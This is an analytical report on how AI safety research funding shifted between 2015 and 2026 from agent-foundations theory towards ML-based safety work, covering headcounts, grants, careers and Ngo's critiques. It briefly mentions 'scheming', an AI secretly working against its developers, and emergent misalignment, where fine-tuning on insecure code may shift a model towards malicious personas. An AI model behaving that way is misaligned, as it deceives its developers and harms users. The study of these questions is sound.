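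The method is especially likely to miss theorists because it finds people through their organisations, and the members of MIRI's former team had none. The list has separate entries for two individuals, but neither is from MIRI. Planned attendance at a specialist conference suggests a larger community. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. Some of them were probably students or had other jobs, but even if all 35 had worked full-time on agent foundations, they would have made up only about 5% of the field.

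Arb counted people by research agenda instead of by employer. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and were not specialists in most of them, so they usually gave a wide range for the number of people.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds form concepts) | 1–10 |
| Guarantees for safety methods such as debate | 5–10 |
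| Heuristic explanations of neural networks | 1–10 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 |
| Sparse coding, a method in interpretability | 50–100 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |

Adding up these ranges would count some people more than once. Demski, for example, appears under both tiling and agent foundations, and Arb gives no number for agent foundations. The ranges are still far enough apart to compare. The high estimate for tiling researchers is a tenth of the low estimate for researchers reverse-engineering neural networks.

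Work on heuristic explanations and on guarantees for methods such as debate counts as ML-based safety research because it concerns trained systems. Both agendas were about as small as those in agent foundations. Theory of any kind employed few people, though UK AISI supported the theorists working on guarantees.

### What employers and training programmes look for

Technical AI safety grew quickly while agent foundations shrank. One analyst estimated about 300 full-time people in 2022 and about 600 three years later. Staff numbers fitted growth of 21% a year, which adds about 130 positions a year to a field of 620 people. One reader thought growth was slowing in 2025, but the analyst replied that the year was not yet over and some new organisations were still missing from the count.

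This growth created hardly any jobs in agent foundations. Of the listed organisations, 20 began in 2024 or 2025, and none of them works in that field. Six work on interpretability, including Goodfire, with an estimated 29 staff, and Transluce, with 15.

The AI companies were large employers too. The growth analysis counts 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Arb estimated that more than 500 people across the industry worked on what it calls iterative alignment, or repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its outputs to improve it. Arb's figure is larger partly because it includes the teams that finish training a model before release, whose work also makes the product more useful. A machine-learning researcher can join or leave such a team without changing profession.

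Nearly all the company safety teams on Arb's list worked on trained models, so a theorist without machine-learning experience would have had little to offer them. Anthropic had teams for interpretability, control, evaluations and the character of its models, among others. OpenAI had teams for robustness, interpretability and oversight, with one on misalignment to follow. DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group came closest to agent foundations, because it uses formal models to study what agents have reason to do. The list does not show how many vacancies the teams had, and safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies Arb compared.

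Several researchers who commented on AFFINE's proposal said that training programmes mostly prepared people for this kind of work. Lucius Bushnaq often had the impression that graduates of MATS, a large mentoring programme for new safety researchers, had not heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni complained that nearly all such programmes produced programmers for AI companies and people who wrote poor conference papers. He made an exception for PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in people from other disciplines. One of AFFINE's organisers had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, mentored by Benson-Tilsen.

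These commenters were recommending that donors fund a rival programme, and several of them knew its organisers. Bushnaq said he did not know every course, and Benson-Tilsen said his similar impression might be out of date. The programmes they complained about may also be doing what many applicants want. Someone who hopes for a job at Anthropic or UK AISI has good reason to spend three months learning to run experiments.

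Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several safety organisations, called the empirical programmes essential. But she feared that their success would lead the field to favour work it could measure immediately and neglect exploratory work whose value might become clear only later. She wanted separate programmes for the two kinds of work, and said that pressure to produce measurable results had hurt her own research.

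Theory is also harder to teach. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to train alignment researchers, found that students drifted towards easier problems or studied more mathematics instead, where the next step was clear. He doubted that AFFINE's organisers knew which skills they needed to teach. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that he and his colleagues knew about the problem and would work hard to teach those skills, but did not expect most participants to learn them.

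A trainee in machine learning usually finishes with code, an experiment or a paper that an employer can inspect. AFFINE expected its fellows to finish with a better understanding of the problem, and thought it very likely that none would produce a clearly promising result. Ngo, who believed that a lot of progress could still be made in agent foundations, worried that the programme might exclude some of the most interesting candidates by selecting for "decent team players". He cared more about clear thinking than technical skill, although a funder can check technical skill much more easily.

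### Two careers from 2018 to 2026

The following comparison uses two fictional researchers, based on documented grants and jobs. One is a theorist who joined MIRI in 2018, and the other began a machine-learning doctorate that year with an Open Phil AI Fellowship.

| Year | Theorist | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A salaried job at MIRI, which has a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy | A fellowship lasting up to five years |
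| 2022 | The same job, on a team that is not expanding | The end of the doctorate, with openings at universities, companies and nonprofits |
| 2026 | Independent for two years, on short grants and donations | A university, company or nonprofit job, with grants lasting from one to four years |

In 2018 the student and the theorist were about equally secure. The student's funding was guaranteed for longer, but the theorist's employer had several sources of income and had recently hired four full-time researchers. The fellowship was highly competitive, but an unsuccessful applicant could still do a doctorate with university money, whereas a theorist whom MIRI rejected had few other places to apply.

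By 2022 a student of machine-learning safety could choose between several kinds of employer. Ruth Fong, one of the 2018 fellows, was by then at Princeton and received one of Open Philanthropy's deep-learning grants. The average grant in that round was enough for a new professor to hire students and train them in the same subject. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research also had new funding. A graduate who no longer wanted to work on safety could use the same skills elsewhere in the AI industry.

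In 2022, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still had a salary and could think about one problem for years without applying for funding. But MIRI had stopped trying to expand the team, so it had little need for students the theorist might have trained.

The theorist's job lasted about six years, longer than the fellowship, and ended in June 2024. In 2026, the largest grant LTFF normally makes would replace a $100,000 salary for two years, and an average Manifund grant would replace it for three months. The theorist could also apply to Lightcone Commons, or use a record of philosophical progress to compete for one of Coefficient Giving's awards. A university post would be more secure, but a theorist without a doctorate would first have to get one.

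Machine-learning safety researchers also depended on temporary money in 2026. A professor with a 2024 NSF safety award would have to replace it by about 2027 or 2028, and projects under DARPA's AI Forge were limited to a year. But the professor's salary would continue between grants. Researchers at a nonprofit that lost its funding could look for work at dozens of others or at AI companies.

Theorists who had lost their salaries might find it easiest to earn one again by changing fields. Courses such as ARENA teach machine-learning engineering, and policy organisations had grown even faster than technical ones. According to the growth analysis, about 500 people worked in non-technical AI safety in 2025, up from 100 in 2022.

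## Whether funding caused the shift

Between 2015 and 2026, ML-based safety research grew from a few university projects into a field with hundreds of jobs, while agent foundations lost its main employer. These two changes may have different causes. If 18 theorists had worked in a field of 300 people in 2022, and all of them had kept their jobs while the field grew to 620, their share would still have fallen from 6% to about 3%. A funder can therefore reduce theory's share of the field by paying newcomers to do other work, even if no theorist leaves.

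There are four main explanations for the shift, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Funders judged the research on its merits and were right that deep learning would arrive first | Support for theory falls after poor reviews, and the theory proves to be of little use |
| A dominant funder's taste for easily evaluated work drew people away from theory | People who prefer theory take other jobs, and theory recovers when someone else pays for it |
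| The theorists' own leaders lost hope in the programme | Theory declines when the leaders change their minds, even if they still have money |
| The success of deep learning and hiring by AI companies would have been enough under any funder | Researchers make the same move in places that the main funder did not support |

### Whether funders judged the research correctly

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016 that agent foundations would help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some people who enjoy the research now have similar doubts. One early contributor, whom a paper on cooperation cites for its main result, wrote in 2026 that agent foundations has little connection with aligning the AI systems now under development. The contributor called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves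 funding. This view counts for more than it would from a rival, because researchers usually have an interest in promoting their own field.

Other critics doubt that a good theory is possible. They argue that intelligence may be too complicated to have anything like the laws of physics, so a theory of agents would have to rest on very unrealistic assumptions. Richard Ngo, who took up agent foundations about two years ago, replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He thinks it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet.

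One participant in the same discussion pointed out that steam engines preceded thermodynamics by more than a century, and took this to mean that engineers often have to build something before scientists can explain it. Another objected that Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat had made James Watt's improved engine possible. But Black was mainly an experimenter, so the example supports theory that stays close to real systems more than theory about ideal agents.

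Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time of the review, gave a reason to support methods that fall short of a full theory in *Success without dignity*. The essay sketches how people might develop safe AI systems roughly as capable as humans, using measures that "could work" even though anyone could think of ways to defeat them. He accepted that many readers would find this vague and wishful. If he is right, experiments that slightly improve such measures are valuable. Someone who agrees with Soares that alignment requires a principled understanding of how a system reasons would expect the measures to fail when they matter most.

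Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI rose after 2016, though they should have fallen if it had simply followed its advisers' judgement. However, the size of these general-support grants is poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the theory. Its 2021 call for proposals accepted only projects on deep learning, which is better evidence that the judgement affected what it funded.

### The 20-year forecast and the value of theory

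Halfway through the advisers' 20-year timeframe, AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but deep learning looks much more likely to produce transformative AI by 2036 than it did in 2016.

Ngo accepts this even though he is a critic of the funders. In *What just happened?* (2026), part of his history of the field, he writes that events have vindicated the intuition that people could build what Christiano called "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. This was not obvious at the time. He recalls Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, arguing for timelines of about six years in a 2019 presentation there. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

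The advisers therefore deserve some credit for taking deep learning seriously so early, but that does not show that theory was worthless. Ngo argues that Christiano treated work on prosaic AGI as an alternative to understanding intelligence, and that MIRI made much the same assumption because it wanted that understanding mainly to build an aligned AGI from scratch. Both overlooked the possibility that developers might build AGI without understanding intelligence, and that researchers might then use a theory of intelligence to align it. A theory of pressure can likewise help an engineer stop a boiler from exploding even if the person who built it never studied the theory. This possibility is why Ngo is now excited about agent foundations.

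So far this is only a hope. Ngo admires a 2013 paper by Christiano and others on truth in probabilistic logic, which a logic professor told him belonged in every logic textbook. The professor's praise is for the logic and does not show that the paper helps align neural networks. Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's history had the impression that not much had come out of agent foundations.

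Any comparison of results should also account for effort. Ten theorists working for ten years put in 100 person-years, while a field of 600 people puts in six times as much in a single year. The smaller group would probably have produced less even if its approach were better.

The much larger effort in ML-based research has not solved the problem either. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, members of UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, formed a nonprofit called Sequent because they believed alignment was "not on track". They planned to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. The researcher who took over the Alignment Research Center that year argued in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and that the safety community undervalues ambitious theoretical work. The centre was hiring, so its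 new leader had a reason to make the work sound important. But neither group proposed returning to MIRI's agenda, and both included people with direct experience of the field's other approaches.

The forecast about deep learning has therefore held up well so far. But nobody has done enough work to say confidently whether a theory of agents could help with deep learning systems.

### Jobs and the dominant funder

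The argument that Open Philanthropy had too much influence was already common in July 2023, when researchers discussed the post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For several years, its author had mostly heard from grantmakers that they had money left over after funding every project and person they found promising, but that had reversed within a month or two. One commenter blamed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, saying that its money had encouraged many people to start projects and that they all applied to the remaining funders once that money disappeared.

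Commenters on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* compared the grants that Open Philanthropy and LTFF had made for AI safety in 2022.

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $70 million | About $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | About $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

LTFF depended on Open Philanthropy for part of its budget. One commenter estimated the share at about 40%, and another believed it had historically been about two-thirds. LTFF still made its decisions fairly independently, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could get a second opinion there.

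One commenter suggested that a known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from LTFF. Both grants take a similar amount of administrative work, and a funder is more likely to trust an organisation it knows. Another commenter thought the difference came from whether the grantmaker knew the applicant, and that well-known people were more likely to start organisations. On either account, unknown people working alone are at a disadvantage, and many people who want to start theoretical research are in that position.

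A commenter who worked at FAR, an AI safety research organisation, thought Open Philanthropy handled its position well, for instance by being careful about its power over grantees and giving exit grants to organisations it stopped supporting. The commenter still thought it was unhealthy for most people in the field to depend on one funder.

In 2026 another critic connected this dependence to the decline of theory. The critic thought Open Philanthropy was counting on AI systems to help solve alignment, and was funding research to make current systems safe enough for this. Academics could make progress on such research, and reviewers could assess it fairly easily. But the critic argued that people who want a human-level system to solve alignment need to know what to ask it and how to recognise a safe answer, which requires more philosophy and mathematics than anyone has yet done. In the critic's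 view, Open Philanthropy was funding too little of that work, so promising people who would rather work on theory were doing research they did not believe in "because that's where the jobs are".

The critic had recently met two people who had partly burned out for this reason. Two acquaintances of a committed critic are a small and possibly biased sample, but this is direct testimony that people took other work against their own preferences, as the explanation predicts. Ngo also wrote in 2026 that most of the money and jobs were in the part of AI safety closest to effective altruism, while most of the people producing important new concepts were outside it.

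Headcounts cannot show how many frustrated theorists there are. Arb Research admitted that its 2025 review, funded by Coefficient Giving, had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", such as questions that someone can already write a paper about. Someone who gave up theory for an interpretability job appears in such a review as an interpretability researcher.

### Open Philanthropy's side of the argument

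Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered the charge directly. At a conference in 2023, some of its staff told one of the commenters that they were short of qualified grantmakers and could not hand out money fast enough. Another commenter doubted this because Open Philanthropy had raised its standards after FTX collapsed and had said it did so because it was short of money. It may have been short of both grantmakers and money.

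A shortage of grantmakers would favour experiments over theory. Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. If a grantmaker can assess an experimental proposal in five hours, they can assess 20 in that time. A funder with too few staff could therefore neglect theory even if it had no objection to it.

Open Philanthropy also became more willing to hear arguments about its priorities than in 2021. When it published its guide to the 2025 call, it asked LessWrong readers for feedback on its ranking of the areas.

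Ngo thinks the main mistake came much earlier. By his figures, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI received less than 10% of this money, although its staff had taken the risks of advanced AI seriously long before most of the other recipients. Ngo believes Karnofsky gave the most money to the institutions with the most conventional prestige.

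This describes the amounts fairly, but MIRI's share was also small partly because Open Philanthropy limited its support to about half of MIRI's budget. To fund more theory, Open Philanthropy would have had to drop that limit or find theorists elsewhere.

### What translation gained and lost

Ngo also thinks Open Philanthropy did harm by pushing alignment researchers to engage with mainstream machine learning on its own terms. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he writes that before there was strong experimental evidence, trying to express their ideas in concepts that machine-learning researchers already used was slow and unrewarding. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to alignment researchers, partly because the two groups thought in different terms and partly, Ngo believes, because the machine-learning researchers were looking for reasons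 to disagree. Even those who accepted an idea seldom pursued its implications, since doing so might have affected their careers and how they saw themselves.

One of Ngo's examples is "goal misgeneralisation", a term for a system that learns the wrong goal from its training. Suppose a robot trains in buildings where every exit has a green door, then heads for a green cupboard in a new building. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green door" fit the training equally well, so nothing in the training makes either of them correct. Ngo considers this the real problem. He thinks the machine-learning term made some alignment researchers more confused about it, because the term suggests that there was a correct way to generalise and the robot missed it.

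He also criticises OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which examined whether a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. He thought it unpromising from the start because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. A commenter replied that this was deliberate, since the purpose was to put alignment in a form machine-learning researchers could contribute to, but agreed that it had not worked out.

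Ngo includes himself in the criticism. The main purpose of his paper on the alignment problem from a deep-learning perspective was more or less translation, and he now values it much less. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his history, quotes his later description of the mistake as trading clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology".

He does see some benefits, because machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers state their ideas precisely and connect them to existing literature. He is less sure that translation was a mistake for Owain Evans's research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt. Putting the idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others design interesting experiments.

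Ngo's solution is to protect new ideas from machine-learning criticism until they are strong enough to withstand it, but this would protect bad ideas too. His commenters disagreed about one possible case, the idea that a language model can play many characters, or "personas", and that fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, may shift the model towards characters who would write such code, including malicious ones.

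One commenter thought this idea had guided Evans's work on emergent misalignment. Another considered research on personas unfalsifiable and preferred the ordinary safety work done at AI companies, which at least concerns the models that might soon help build their successors. A third rejected Ngo's suggestion that Anthropic was only beginning to adopt the idea, and thought recent research was largely meant to explain it to less convinced companies and to find its limits by experiment. If so, translation was still going on in 2026, and some researchers found it useful.

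The commenters also disagreed about how much conceptual work has to come before experiments. Ngo thinks words such as "scheming", which describes an AI system secretly working against its developers, are too vague to support clear thinking. The third commenter had not found that researchers treated scheming as a simple yes-or-no property, and did not want them to delay experiments until everybody agreed on what "alignment" meant. Ngo's view implies that funders should pay for conceptual work before many of the experiments, while the third commenter's view implies that the experiments can help improve the concepts.

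### Whether grant applications required translation

There is no documented case of a theorist rewriting a grant proposal in machine-learning terms to suit Open Philanthropy. The idea that this happened is inferred from the funder's 2021 and 2025 calls for proposals, which were mostly for theory with a use in machine learning. An applicant with a more abstract idea would have had to restate it or apply elsewhere.

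The effect of grants is also hard to separate from that of other pressures. In another online discussion, one alignment researcher argued that people working on AI risk in computer science departments, including those at CHAI, put a great deal of effort into communicating their ideas to the machine-learning community. They had to convince colleagues, students and conference reviewers, so they would have done some of this regardless of who funded their research. The same researcher suspected that the field was already doing slightly too much of it.

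In one well-documented case of translation, the funder itself, UK AISI, restated alignment problems in the language of complexity theory, learning theory and economics for the Alignment Project. This suggests that the pressure Ngo objects to need not favour machine learning, because a funder can choose which field's language to use.

Researchers whose ideas don't fit any established language are worse off. One reader of Ngo's post wanted to approach alignment using ideas from embodied cognitive science, which treats thinking as involving the body and its surroundings. Technical researchers found these ideas foreign, and the people who understood them lacked the technical training to develop them. The reader's projects stopped because they had no realistic audience.

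### When MIRI's leaders changed their minds

The order of events at MIRI does not fit the idea that Open Philanthropy's grants drew it away from theory. MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda three months before its first grant from Open Philanthropy, and received its largest three years after making a different kind of research its main focus. MIRI may have known what Open Philanthropy would like, since the two had been talking for years. But MIRI's 2017 engineering project was an attempt to replace ordinary machine learning, which was unlikely to please a funder that wanted closer contact with the field.

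MIRI still had substantial reserves when it closed its agent foundations team in 2024, so the closure fits the leaders' loss of hope much better than a lack of funding.

The pessimism of MIRI's leaders cannot explain the growth of ML-based research, however, because they were at least as pessimistic about that research. Their pessimism is also a poor guide to the prospects of theoretical research in general. After the closure, one reader agreed that the work MIRI had supported was unlikely to produce many useful results, but was still hopeful about several other theoretical programmes, including research on how minds form abstractions and on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Most of these programmes had not interested MIRI's leaders. Ngo thinks the former members of MIRI's team are still doing excellent work.

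MIRI closed the team because two leaders had become pessimistic, and years of limited funding elsewhere help to explain why the team's members had nowhere similar to go. The leaders' change of mind would have done less damage in a field with many employers.

### Hiring by AI companies

If deep learning's success was enough to cause the shift, people should have moved towards machine learning without Open Philanthropy's help. Some evidence suggests they did. At a 2023 conference in London, a commenter on the grantmaking post was stunned by how many skilled people were moving into interpretability from fields outside alignment. These people had never been alignment theorists, so nobody had drawn them away from theory. Later, apparently without a philanthropic partner, the US government launched AI Forge, which heavily emphasizes interpretability and control.

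Companies also had commercial reasons to hire safety researchers. Ngo describes how work on human feedback at OpenAI led to InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A method that makes a small model more useful than a much larger one will attract investment even from people who don't care about alignment, and agent foundations offered companies no comparable return.

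Access to models may also have drawn people to the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without it. Theorists do not need this access, but a newcomer choosing between subjects may still want to work where the latest systems are.

But Open Philanthropy also helped one of these companies, OpenAI, get started. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was meant to be about 3% of the donations OpenAI expected. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion but reportedly gave only about $133 million, so Open Philanthropy's share came to about 23%. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy at the same time. Open Philanthropy disclosed that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

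Ngo concedes that OpenAI's size and prestige might have redirected the field anyway, but he thinks OpenAI had authority on alignment largely because respected alignment researchers chose to join it. Without them, other researchers could have dismissed its approach to safety more easily. His argument is plausible for the years around 2017, when OpenAI was small and relied partly on donations. It matters less for later years, when investors provided sums that no AI safety donor could match. DeepMind, which also hired safety researchers, started without Open Philanthropy's money.

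Deep learning would probably have drawn most new researchers towards machine learning whoever funded the field. Open Philanthropy's fellowships, university grants and support for OpenAI made the move earlier and easier. No one knows how large this effect was, because there is no similar field in which a large donor funded theory instead.

### What more money for theory could have bought

A larger grant to MIRI in 2017 might not have produced more agent foundations research, because MIRI could have spent it on its engineering project. A donor who wanted more theory would have had to fund theorists' positions directly, preferably at more than one institution.

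The commenters in 2023 disagreed about whether this works. One proposed a simple model in which the amount of good research in a field depends on how easily researchers can test their ideas, who entered the field first and how many secure positions the field has. The commenter attributed much of France's success in pure mathematics to its large number of permanent, publicly funded posts. Under this model, a few dozen such posts could have sustained agent foundations research through changes of attitude at MIRI or Open Philanthropy.

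Another commenter expected public money to do more harm than good because politicians cannot judge alignment research and would rely on whoever appeared to be an expert. The commenter thought large sums would attract people with relabelled projects, who would soon outnumber everyone else and set the standards for later grants. Alignment also has no equivalent, the commenter argued, of the clinical trials that eventually show which ideas work in medicine. Others replied that universities already support much specialised research that politicians do not understand, and that private funders of AI safety also often rely on superficial signs of quality.

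The Alignment Project has since shown that a government can choose what to fund more carefully than this commenter feared. Specialists wrote the agenda, and some of the money went to theory, as one would expect from the argument about a dominant funder. Most of that theory, however, concerned learning systems. It is too early to know how good the results will be.

Private donors have also tried to make up for the shortage. Ngo reported in *ricraz's Shortform* that he had given away about $460,000, of which $100,000 was Manifund's and the rest his own. He could afford this because he had sold some of his OpenAI shares. He also discussed Sahil, a researcher whose plans he found ambitious and philosophically coherent, though he was unsure they would succeed. The $460,000 would pay one researcher $100,000 a year for less than five years.

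Even with permanent posts, the work would have been hard to judge. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that mathematicians can verify a proof, but an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real systems. More posts would almost certainly have produced more theorems, but a funder would still have had to decide whether they were relevant to real systems.
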